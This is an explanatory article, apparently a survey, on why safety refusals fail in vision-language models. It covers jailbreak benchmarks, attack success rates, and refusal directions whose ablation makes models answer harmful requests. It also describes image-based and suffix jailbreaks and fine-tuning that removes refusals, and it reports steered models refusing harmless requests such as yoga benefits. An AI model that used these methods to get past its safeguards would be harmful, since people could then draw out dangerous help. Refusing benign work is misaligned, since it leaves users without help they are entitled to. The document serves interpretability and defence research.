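# Why safety behaviour breaks in multimodal models: explanations from attention, latent-space geometry and refusal directions

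## What breaks in a multimodal model, and how do researchers look inside it?

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images, audio or video as well as text; a vision-language model takes images and text. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or violence. Many vision-language models are built from a language model that has already had this training, and they inherit its refusals imperfectly. A model that refuses a request as text will sometimes answer it when a picture comes with it. Researchers call such an answer a jailbreak, and they measure how often jailbreaks happen by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside a network, disagree about whether the fault lies in how the network represents the request, in the link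 between that representation and refusal, or in how attention moves between picture and text.

### How large the failure is

Much of this research starts from two measurements on LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model from 2023. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a blank image to a harmful text prompt raised the attack success rate of the 7-billion-parameter version by 28.13% on the HADES dataset. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that moving the harmful content from the text into an image raised the rate for the 13-billion-parameter version by 28.36% on another dataset, MM-SafetyBench.

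HADES comes from Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*. (The name first belonged to an attack method in the same paper; later work uses it for the data.) The dataset holds 750 harmful instructions in five categories: violence, financial crime, privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse. Each instruction has a photograph from the web that matches its harmful keyword. Li and colleagues ran several models on the instructions alone, then with a blank image, then with the matching photograph, and let a classifier decide which answers were harmful. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

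| Model | Text only | Blank image | Harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.13 | 54.13 | 68.13 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 8.67 | 34.00 | 43.87 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 2.80 | 8.80 | 23.47 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 0.00 | 23.33 | 30.67 |
| GPT-4V | 4.80 | 3.87 | 7.20 |

The blank image lowers LLaVA-1.5's score by 28.00 percentage points here, close to the 28.13 that Wei and colleagues quote, but it does not lower GPT-4V's score. Even in 2024, not every model showed this effect, and an image can also make a model refuse more often.

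MM-SafetyBench has 1,680 prompts in 13 categories. Each prompt comes with three pictures, one generated by Stable Diffusion, one showing the harmful keyword as typography, and one combining the two. How often attacks succeed depends a good deal on the kind of picture. Zou and colleagues report that the average attack success rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B was 49.2% with text alone. It fell slightly to 45.4% with the generated picture, but rose to 69.3% with typography and 70.5% with both.

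The image's relevance to the question also seems to matter. *MM-SafetyBench* (2023) reports that LLaVA-1.5 refused or issued warnings when the image was unrelated to the question, and that the attack success rate rose significantly when the image was relevant. The paper hypothesizes that a relevant image activates the part of the model that links vision to language, which was typically trained without safety examples. The HADES result is hard to reconcile with this, because a blank image is also unrelated to the question. Part of the conflict may come from grouping warnings with refusals, since a model can warn and still comply.

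Newer models behave differently. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but no flagship from mid-2026 or later. It combined 272 harmful goals with six ways of framing the request, such as fiction or academic analysis, and five kinds of picture. Average attack success ranged from 2.17% for GPT-5 to 78.38% for GLM-4.6V. In a separate comparison using control images, attacks succeeded 34.77% of the time with no image, 36.96% with a blank image and 47.73% with a picture of an authorization document. The paper's per-model figures imply that these three rates are averages over only four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5.

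A blank image thus adds about two points here, compared with 28 on LLaVA-1.5. The two figures are not directly comparable, because every MMJailBench prompt already has an adversarial framing, and framing affected the results more than images did. But two other 2026 studies had similar results. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), human raters scored answers to 726 prompts, half of them with an image. GPT-5 produced harmful content on 27% of the prompts with an image and 26% of the text-only ones; the figures were 19% and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 50% and 60% for Pixtral Large. In *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), switching modality from turn to turn did not consistently raise attack success in the six multimodal models evaluated.

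Studies of mechanism rely heavily on LLaVA-1.5 and models of its generation, where the failure is large and easy to produce. Their explanations may not fully apply to newer models, where the remaining effect appears to depend more on what the picture shows, and it varies a lot between models.

### Three kinds of harmful input

The two LLaVA-1.5 measurements use different datasets and different kinds of harmful input. One adds a blank image to a HADES prompt. This input is explicitly harmful, because the text alone states the harm. In the other, Zou and colleagues move the harm into the picture and leave the text neutral, which makes the input implicitly harmful. For example, a request for a way to hack into personal devices becomes a request about "this activity", beside a picture of hacking.

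Another kind is compositional, where the image and text are harmless separately but harmful together. For example, a user might send a photograph of bleach next to an ammonia-based cleaner and ask whether the two products can go into one bucket. The model should warn the user that the mixture gives off toxic gas, but a check that inspects the image and text separately finds nothing wrong with either.

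Later disputes depend on which kind of data a study used. Wei and colleagues object to implicitly harmful data because the text changes along with the image, so a jailbreak may come from the new wording rather than the image. They also argue that some harms are hard to show in a picture. A model can infer a bomb from an image, but it can hardly infer fraud or a privacy violation, so it may answer because it has not understood the request.

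Zou and colleagues partly answer the first objection. To make the text-only counterpart of each input, they keep the neutral text and replace the image with a caption written by a vision-language model, instead of using the original harmful sentence. This keeps wording and content roughly constant while the modality changes, but the results then also depend on the quality of the caption.

Using explicitly harmful data avoids both problems but addresses a narrower question. The text already reveals the harm, so a model that recognizes it here may still miss harm that appears only in the image. MM-SafetyBench includes an explicit and an implicit version of every prompt. The original HADES has no neutral versions, so Wei and colleagues took them from later work.

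### Who decides that an attack succeeded

For $N$ requests with responses $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the attack success rate is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[J(y_i) = \text{harmful}],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Everything depends on the judge $J$.

The simplest way to judge a response is to search it for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A response that contains one counts as a refusal, and any other response counts as a jailbreak. Wei and colleagues point out that a short list misses refusals, a long one catches answers that are not refusals, and no single list suits the style of every model. Their own list includes "As an", which could appear in a compliant answer. The method also counts an irrelevant or garbled reply as a successful attack, which is a concern with weak vision models.

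Zou and colleagues judge responses by keywords, which may have affected their MM-SafetyBench figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B. They report eight of the 13 categories separately, and these average 22.5% on text alone and 52.7% with typography. The overall text average is 49.2%, so the other five must average about 92% on text alone, assuming all categories weigh the same. Almost all of the typography's effect therefore comes from the eight. A keyword judge would produce this pattern if the other five categories contain many questions that a model can answer without refusing and without doing much harm.

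A second option is a classifier trained to recognize harmful text, such as Beaver-dam-7B, which Li and colleagues used, or Llama-Guard-4-12B. Classifiers assess an answer's content, but they can miss a harmful answer that is incomplete or avoids explicit words, and flag a safe one that is complicated. Wei and colleagues combine a keyword list with two such models and count a response as a jailbreak when at least two of the three flag it.

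A general language model with a written rubric can do the same job. In MMJailBench, GPT-5 scores each response from 1 (refusal or safe answer) to 5 (detailed operational guidance), and a score of 4 or more counts as a successful jailbreak. GPT-5 also flags responses that misread the task. Models misread 4.14% of instructions shown as text inside an image, against 0.37% of typed instructions. Excluding the misread cases raised the success rate for the image version from 40.59% to 42.34%, still below the 50.89% for typed text. GPT-5's scores agreed closely with those of human experts.

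The threshold for counting an attack as successful matters as much as the choice of judge. Attacks on GPT-5 succeed about 2% of the time in MMJailBench and about 27% of the time in the study by Ford and colleagues, who count any harmful content as a success. The prompts also differ, so these numbers don't show how much of the gap comes from the threshold. Comparing conditions within one study is reasonable, but absolute rates mostly can't be compared across studies.

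### From the picture to the first word

Li and colleagues write the usual design of a vision-language model in one line:

$$y = \mathcal{M}([\mathbf{W} \cdot \mathbf{E}(i),\, t]).$$

The image $i$ first passes through a vision encoder $\mathbf{E}$, a network that typically cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A projector $\mathbf{W}$ then maps these vectors into the space in which the language model $\mathcal{M}$ represents words. The resulting vectors, called visual tokens, are combined with the tokens of the text $t$ in one sequence, and the language model processes both in the same way.

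That processing runs through a stack of decoder layers. At each layer every token has a hidden state, a vector of typically several thousand numbers, and the layer updates it in two steps. Attention brings in information from other tokens; a small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector on its own. Attention works through many heads in parallel. In one head, token $i$ gives token $j$ the attention weight

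$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})},$$

where the head computes a query vector $q_i$ from token $i$ and a key vector $k_j$ from token $j$, both of length $d_k$. The head then averages a third set of vectors, the values, with these weights. The weights that one token gives out sum to 1, so any share that goes to visual tokens is a share that text tokens do not get.

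The sum covers only positions up to $i$ because each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The last input token is therefore the only one with access to the whole picture and the whole request. The model uses this token's hidden state at the top layer to compute a probability for every possible first token of the answer. Many refusals open with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so the first token strongly affects whether the model refuses, which is why most of the analyses read the last input token's hidden state.

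LLaVA-1.5 was built from the language model Vicuna, which answered 28.93% of the HADES instructions harmfully. After training on images, LLaVA-1.5 answered 26.13% of them harmfully when they came as text, so the training had not weakened its refusal of plain-text requests. In MiniGPT-v2 it apparently had, since the rate rose from 0.13% to 8.67%. With the same weights, LLaVA-1.5 refuses a prompt without the blank image but complies when the image is added. The failure therefore arises while the model is running, from the effect of the visual tokens on the hidden states.

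### The tools

Write $h^{\ell}(x)$ for the hidden state of the last token at layer $\ell$ on input $x$. The simplest thing to compute is the modality-induced shift, the change in this vector when an image comes in:

$$\Delta h^{\ell} = h^{\ell}(\text{image and text}) - h^{\ell}(\text{text only}).$$

A shift has thousands of components, most of which presumably concern what the picture shows and not whether the request is acceptable. To pick out the part that bears on safety, researchers need a direction to measure along. They usually get one from a difference of means: they average the hidden states of one group of inputs, average those of another, and subtract,

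$$d^{\ell} = \mu_A^{\ell} - \mu_B^{\ell}.$$

What the direction means depends on which groups are compared. Zou and colleagues subtract harmful text requests from harmless ones, while Wei and colleagues subtract harmful inputs that the model refused from harmful inputs that it answered. The judge sorts the inputs into these last two groups. A wrong label distorts the direction, so for this step Wei and colleagues keep only examples on which all three of their judges agree.

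Projection measures how far a vector reaches along a direction. The projection of $h$ onto $d$ is the number $h \cdot \hat{d}$, where $\hat{d} = d/\|d\|$ is $d$ scaled to length 1. Cosine similarity divides this number by the length of $h$, so it compares only direction. It ranges from −1 (opposite) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (same direction). For example, if $h = (3, 4)$ and $\hat{d} = (1, 0)$, the projection is 3, and since $h$ has length 5, the cosine similarity is 0.6. A long shift can have a large projection along a direction even if it points mostly in other directions.

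A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a property from a model's hidden states. It takes a weighted sum of a hidden state's components and converts it into a probability, such as the probability that a request is harmful. Zou and colleagues train a separate probe for each layer on four fifths of their examples and test it on the remaining fifth. High accuracy on the held-out examples shows that the layer contains the information in a form that a straight boundary can separate. It does not show that the model uses that information or that the probe can be used to control the property.

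For control, researchers intervene while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state,

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \hat{d},$$

and the researcher watches whether refusals become more or less frequent as $\alpha$ changes. Ablation takes something away. To ablate a direction one subtracts the component along it, $h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$, which turns the $(3, 4)$ of the example into $(0, 4)$. To ablate an attention head one replaces its output with zeros or with an average. If refusal changes afterwards, the behaviour depended in some way on what went missing.

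Activation patching is more specific. The researcher runs the same request twice, for instance one that the model refuses as text but answers when an image is added. The researcher then copies a hidden state from the refused run into the same layer of the answered run and lets the computation continue. If the model now refuses, the copied state carried whatever made the difference. Visual tokens lengthen the sequence, so most positions in the two runs do not line up by index, but the last token of one run still corresponds to the last token of the other.

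## How do language models represent harmfulness and refusal?

Most explanations of multimodal jailbreaks start from work on text-only models. In the best-known result, researchers switched refusal on and off in a range of chat models by changing a single direction in their hidden states. Some later studies separate a model's recognition of harm from its refusal, and others find that more than one direction affects refusal.

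### One direction that controls refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions, such as a request for phishing ideas, and 128 harmless ones, such as a request to describe two benefits of going to college. They subtracted the model's mean activation on the harmless instructions from its mean activation on the harmful ones.

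A chat model receives each instruction inside a template. The template adds a few tokens after the instruction to mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Because these tokens follow the instruction, their hidden states can reflect the whole request. Arditi and colleagues computed a difference of means at each of these tokens in every layer, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens yields 160 candidate directions.

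The researchers used 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless instructions to choose among the candidate directions. They chose the one whose ablation most reduced the probability of refusing harmful instructions, subject to three conditions. Adding the direction had to make the model refuse harmless instructions, and ablating it had to leave the answers to harmless instructions almost unchanged. The direction also had to come from the first four fifths of the layers, because one too close to the output might just encode the opening word of "I cannot". In nine of the 13 models the chosen direction came from the last token, and the chosen layers ranged from about a quarter to three quarters of the way through the network. The method therefore found candidates by contrasting harmful with harmless instructions, but chose among them by their effect on refusal.

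In their main experiment, Arditi and colleagues tested whether refusal needs the chosen direction by ablating it at every layer and token while the models responded to 100 new harmful instructions. Unmodified models refused nearly all of these, but after ablation they refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. The researchers also tested whether the direction is enough to cause refusal by adding it at one layer while the models responded to 100 new harmless instructions, and the models refused these too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Ablation had little effect on most general benchmarks, though scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1 to 6 points.

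These interventions show that the direction causally affects refusal, but refusal doesn't always need it. With the direction removed, Llama-2-7B had an attack success rate of 79.9% on another set of harmful requests when it ran without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). With its default system prompt, the rate was only 22.6%, so something else seems able to keep Llama-2 safe when the direction is missing. Qwen 7B showed no such gap.

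Arditi and colleagues also examined a jailbreak that adds a meaningless string after a harmful request. In Qwen 1.8B, the string reduced the cosine similarity between the last token's hidden state and the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length did not. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the instruction to the string. Images also add tokens that can compete for attention, which makes this result a natural comparison for multimodal work, but the analysis covers only one string and one model.

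It is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say that the name "refusal direction" describes the direction's effect, and that the direction could represent a concept such as harm or danger instead.

### A worked example

Suppose hidden states had only two components. A model refuses two harmful requests, with hidden states $(4, 6)$ and $(6, 4)$, and answers two harmless ones, with hidden states $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 0)$. The two averages are $(5, 5)$ and $(2, 1)$, so the refusal direction is

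$$d = (5, 5) - (2, 1) = (3, 4), \qquad \|d\| = 5, \qquad \hat{d} = (0.6, 0.8).$$

Now take a new request with hidden state $(4, 2)$. Its projection onto the direction is

$$0.6 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 2 = 4.$$

The projections are 7 for the refused average, 2 for the answered average and 4 for the new request, so the new request lies slightly closer to the answered group. Adding $d$ moves it to $(7, 6)$ and raises its projection to 9, beyond the refused average. Ablating the direction gives $(4, 2) - 4\,(0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, -1.2)$, which has a projection of 0. In a real model, later layers determine whether either change affects the answer.

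Nothing in this calculation tells us whether $d$ stands for harm or for refusal, because the model refused exactly the harmful requests.

### Harm at one token, refusal at another

To distinguish how models represent harmfulness from how they represent refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused, such as a question about the easiest way to "sever" one's employment. Their paper, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied Llama2, Llama3 and Qwen2 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the template.

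At each position, they averaged the hidden states of refused harmful requests and those of answered harmless requests. They then scored the hidden state $h$ of each mismatched request by which average it resembled more:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}}).$$

At the last instruction token, answered harmful requests mostly had positive scores and refused harmless requests mostly had negative ones, so the grouping followed harmfulness. At the last template token, the pattern reversed and the grouping followed refusal, though in Llama2 this happened only in the later layers. When Zhao and colleagues left out the template tokens after the instruction, Llama3 refused 58.9% of harmful instructions instead of 96.0%, and the other two models also refused less often.

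They then computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last template token. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 on Llama2. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, but the harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

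Since both directions can cause refusal, Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which the two should have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

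This is good evidence that the two directions do different things. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's assessment of harm, because "No" is also a natural way to start a refusal. A direction that promotes negative words would produce "No" whether or not that assessment changed. A different test gives some support for the second claim. When Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ablated a refusal direction in the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3, the refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, but the model's moral judgements were essentially unchanged.

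The low cosine similarity is weaker evidence than it seems that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Zhao and colleagues mostly used the same kinds of request for both directions, harmful ones that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. The main difference is the token at which they read the hidden state, and different tokens may carry different information for reasons unrelated to safety. Most of the evidence for a separation therefore comes from the mismatched requests and the question about harm.

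Other work suggests that the degree of separation depends on the layer. *HARC* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compares a harm direction in a multilingual model with the change in hidden state that accompanies refusal, and finds that their cosine similarity has a magnitude of at most 0.10 at every layer. Harmful and harmless requests were easiest to tell apart at layer 9, while the change that accompanies refusal kept growing, from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18.

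If a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, a jailbreak can work either by keeping the model from detecting harm or by keeping it from refusing when it does detect harm. Zhao and colleagues found signs of both. Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal score while the harmfulness score stayed high, but persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness score as well.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 400 harmful instructions paired with compliant answers, after which the models began to accept other harmful instructions. The harmfulness score barely changed, which fits the idea that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. But they also mention similar results for the refusal representation, which is hard to explain if that representation controls refusal. They describe their work as an existence proof and caution that it may not generalize to larger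 models.

### Many directions that control refusal

Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction is enough to control refusal, which leaves open whether others would work too. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues searched for others in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025). They used gradient descent to adjust a vector until adding more of it made refusal more likely, and ablating it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

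They then looked for whole regions of such directions, in the shape of a cone. Given perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ of length 1, the cone is the set of all their combinations with non-negative weights, apart from the zero vector:

$$\left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \right\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

In two dimensions, with $b_1 = (1, 0)$ and $b_2 = (0, 1)$, this is the quarter of the plane where neither component is negative. It contains $(0.6, 0.8)$ but not $(0.6, -0.8)$. The weights cannot be negative because subtracting a vector that promotes refusal would counteract the others.

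Wollschläger and colleagues tested models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families and found cones of up to five dimensions in every model. They checked each cone by ablating 256 directions sampled from it. In principle every direction in a cone controls refusal, but some control it much more effectively than others. As they added dimensions, the weakest sampled directions got considerably worse, especially in smaller models. In Gemma-2-2B, performance dropped markedly beyond four dimensions.

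Perpendicular directions can be part of the same mechanism. If $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular, ablating $v$ from a hidden state leaves the state's projection onto $r$ unchanged at that layer. But the next layer computes its output from the altered hidden state, and how much it writes along $r$ may depend on the component along $v$.

For example, suppose a layer adds half of the first component to the second, so the hidden state $(4, 2)$ becomes $(4, 4)$. If we first ablate the first component, the layer receives $(0, 2)$ and leaves it unchanged. The second component is then 2 instead of 4, even though the two axes are perpendicular. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this kind of effect in practice. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means, and ablating either one reduced the presence of the other in later layers.

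They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, called representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if, at every layer $\ell$ under study,

$$\cos(h^{\ell}, \lambda) = \cos(h^{\ell}_{\text{without } \mu}, \lambda) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(h^{\ell}, \mu) = \cos(h^{\ell}_{\text{without } \lambda}, \mu),$$

where $h^{\ell}_{\text{without } \mu}$ is the hidden state when $\mu$ has been ablated there and in the preceding layers. They found several refusal directions that approximately satisfy this, although each additional one had less effect on refusal. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating several together weakened refusal more than ablating one, as we would expect if they act through partly different mechanisms.

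It is unclear how distinct those mechanisms are. Wollschläger and colleagues trained all the directions towards the same target responses, generated using the difference-of-means direction, and acknowledge that this may limit how different the results can be. Their search also finds directions that can control refusal, but a model may not use all of them when it responds to ordinary requests.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

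Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. A request may be incomplete, assume that the model has a body, or ask for something the model can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including several kinds of harmful request. They derived each direction from 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 benign ones.

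In Gemma-2-9B, these directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety and content policy were more similar to each other than to those for incomplete or unsupported requests. This may explain why Zhao and colleagues found much greater similarity when they compared only categories of harm. In Qwen2, their refusal direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with those for other harms, though the average for harmfulness directions was only 0.6.

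Despite these differences, steering along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on Gemma-2-9B. Joad and colleagues used a test set on which the unmodified model refused half of the prompts it should refuse and half of the benign ones. Every direction raised both rates to more than 90%. The directions differed in the style of refusal they produced. The one for requests that humanize the model led to reminders that it isn't human, for instance, and the one for incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion.

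Directions can differ and still have the same effect if they share a component. Suppose each direction $v_i$ consists of a shared part $s$ and a part $u_i$ of its own, all perpendicular and of length 1:

$$v_i = \sqrt{0.5}\, s + \sqrt{0.5}\, u_i.$$

Any two of these directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the observed range, but adding $\alpha v_i$ always adds about $0.71\alpha$ along $s$. If $s$ determines whether the model refuses and $u_i$ only affects the wording, all 11 directions will be equally effective.

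Joad and colleagues found evidence for a structure like this using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into a few features from a large learned set. Some refusal features appeared in all the categories, but more appeared in only one or a few.

The steering results alone are less convincing. Joad and colleagues chose strengths that produced refusal on at least 90% of the harmful prompts they used for tuning, and when a model refuses almost everything, refusal rates can differ little between directions. However, they report that both refusal rates also rose together at lower strengths. The other two models had exceptions. In Qwen-7B, for example, the direction for incomplete requests left both rates at about 50%.

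Ablation shows more of the differences. On Gemma, ablating the direction for any single category turned at most 14.1% of refusals into answers, while ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 81.1%. The simple model above predicts this pattern, because removing one $v_i$ from a hidden state that lies along $s$ leaves half of the shared component. Averaging all 11 directions largely cancels their individual parts, so removing that average leaves only a twelfth. The real directions don't fit the model exactly. It is also puzzling that ablating a safety direction turned only 1.8% of the refusals in the combined test on Gemma, since the paper reports that ablating this direction made safety-related refusals collapse.

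### What papers mean by "refusal direction"

Papers use the name "refusal direction" for directions computed by comparing different groups of inputs. Arditi and colleagues compare harmful requests with harmless ones, and *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) does the same with 450 prompts of each kind. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) and Reblitz-Richardson instead compare prompts that the model refused with prompts it did not refuse, though both cite Arditi and colleagues for the method. Wei and colleagues also compare refused inputs with those the model did not refuse, but use only harmful inputs.

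For Arditi and colleagues the choice made little difference, since their models refused nearly all harmful instructions. They also removed from their validation and test sets any harmful instruction that a model was likely to answer and any harmless one that it was likely to refuse. The definitions diverge when harm and refusal stop matching. Suppose that the fifth request in the worked example, at $(4, 2)$, was harmful but the model answered it. The same five points now give three directions:

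| Groups compared | Direction |
|---|---|
| Harmful minus harmless | (2.67, 3.00) |
| Refused minus answered | (2.33, 3.67) |
| Refused harmful minus answered harmful | (1.00, 3.00) |

The second and third directions are about 9 and 23 degrees from the first. In a real model, the groups also differ in other ways. Refused requests tend to be more harmful than answered ones, so comparing them still mixes harm with refusal. Using only harmful requests reduces this problem, but the ones a model refuses may be more blatant than the ones it answers.

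The direction also depends on which token it is read from. Zhao and colleagues derive their harmfulness direction from nearly the same contrast as Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, but they read it at the end of the instruction instead of in the template. Two studies can therefore use similar prompts and formulas but give the resulting directions different names.

Mismatches between harm and refusal are common in vision-language models, as LLaVA-1.5's results on HADES show. If an image moves the representation of a harmful request away from the "refusal direction", the model may have represented the request as less harmful, or it may have represented the harm and still not refused. A direction computed from harmful and harmless requests cannot by itself distinguish these explanations.

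## What does adding an image do to the representation of a harmful request?

A vision-language model might answer harmful requests because training on images damaged its earlier safety training, or because the safety training survived but an image in the prompt keeps it from working. Researchers proposed both explanations in 2024. In the best-known version of the second, the image moves the hidden state of a harmful request towards the region where harmless requests lie.

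### Did the model forget its safety training?

The case for forgetting comes from Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*. They gave the same text requests, without any image, to vision-language models and to the language models from which developers had built them. Any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a successful attack. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

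| Language model → vision-language model | AdvBench | AdvBench with a line urging agreement | XSTest, unsafe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.28 → 6.45 | 69.42 → 78.27 | 9.50 → 26.50 |
| Vicuna-13B → LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.38 → 2.12 | 49.81 → 74.23 | 5.50 → 10.00 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat → MiniGPT-v2 | 0.00 → 19.04 | 7.50 → 22.50 | 3.00 → 16.50 |

AdvBench consists of harmful instructions, while XSTest mixes unsafe questions with safe ones that only look unsafe, such as how to shoot a photo. The vision-language models answered more of the safe questions too. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 91.2% of them, compared with 74.0% for Vicuna, so training on images seems to have made the model more likely to answer in general.

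Zong and colleagues suspected that harmful examples in LLaVA's training data had weakened its safety behaviour. A safety classifier flagged 247 such examples, but removing them restored only part of the lost safety. The retrained 7B model still answered 22.5% of the unsafe XSTest questions.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, found a much larger loss of safety. After they adapted LLaMA-2 Chat 7B on LLaVA's training data, with unsafe text and images filtered out, its average attack success rate on two text-only benchmarks rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. A classifier judged these answers, so the loss isn't just an artefact of judging answers by searching for refusal phrases. *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (2024) also compared vision-language models with the language models they were built on, and concluded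 that visual training damages their safeguards.

In *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) argue instead that visual fine-tuning leaves safety training "largely intact" and that the image in the prompt causes the safety failures. As evidence, they plotted last-layer hidden states from three vision-language models and the language models they were built on. Safe and unsafe text-only instructions formed separate groups both before and after visual fine-tuning, but the groups overlapped when an image accompanied the instructions.

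The overlap may be partly an artefact of how Guo and colleagues averaged the hidden states. For text inputs they averaged over the text tokens, but for image inputs they also included the visual tokens, and one image can have hundreds of them. Their dataset pairs each safe image with both a safe and an unsafe instruction. If the image comes before the text, as is usual in LLaVA models, the visual tokens cannot attend to the instruction, so their hidden states are the same in both cases. Including them would bring the two averages closer together, even if the text tokens distinguished the two inputs perfectly.

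Attack success rates support the reply better, at least for LLaVA-1.5. Given text alone, it was only slightly less safe than Vicuna on AdvBench and no less safe on HADES. But it did considerably worse on XSTest, and the models built from Llama-2 lost far more safety. The amount of forgetting therefore varies by model and test.

Forgetting also cannot explain why adding an image changes a model's answer when its weights stay the same. It might still contribute, because if training has already made the model more likely to answer harmful requests, a smaller effect from the image may be enough to make it answer.

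### A shift away from text

In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, first posted in 2024, Liu, Shang and colleagues proposed that adding an image shifts the hidden state away from the region that text occupies, into one where the language model's safety training does not carry over. They hypothesized that this happens because developers usually train the vision encoder and the language model separately.

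They tested this with five versions of each input. Three included an image: the original, a version with added noise, or a blank. The other two were text only, with either a caption in place of the image or just the request. On VLSafe, a dataset of 1,110 harmful requests with harmless pictures, the percentages of unsafe responses were:

| Input | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
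| Request only | 1.91 | 0.68 | 4.13 |
| Request and caption | 5.52 | 1.25 | 5.32 |
| Request and original image | 61.53 | 31.80 | 57.09 |
| Request and noisy image | 57.21 | 32.88 | 55.29 |
| Request and blank image | 56.87 | 38.51 | 52.36 |

In VLSafe, the text states the harm and the model doesn't need the picture to answer, so it has no harmful picture to misunderstand. The image's content hardly matters, and a caption with similar content has little effect. This is good evidence that the presence of an image can itself weaken refusal in these models. The size of the effect is less certain, because the judge, another language model, counted a reply as safe only if it was a refusal, so a reply that merely described the picture may have counted as unsafe. The effect was also smaller on a second dataset of jailbreak prompts collected online, where LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe responses to 12.73%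 of the prompts without an image and to between 21.52% and 25.76% with one.

Liu and colleagues looked for the shift by applying principal component analysis to the last token's hidden state at the top layer. This method finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most, and the first two serve as the axes of a two-dimensional plot. Inputs with images, including blank images, were clearly separate from text-only inputs in all three models.

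The plots show a shift, but they don't connect it to safety. A model has to represent the presence of an image somehow, so adding one would presumably shift the representation of a harmless request too. The directions of greatest variation also may not be the ones that affect refusal.

Liu and colleagues looked for that connection by reversing the shift. Write $h_{\text{image}}$ for the hidden state with the original image, $h_{\text{text}}$ for the state with the request alone, and $h_{\text{blank}}$ for the state with a meaningless image such as a blank. Their method, called CMRM, replaces $h_{\text{image}}$ with

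$$\hat{h} = h_{\text{image}} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{text}} - h_{\text{blank}}),$$

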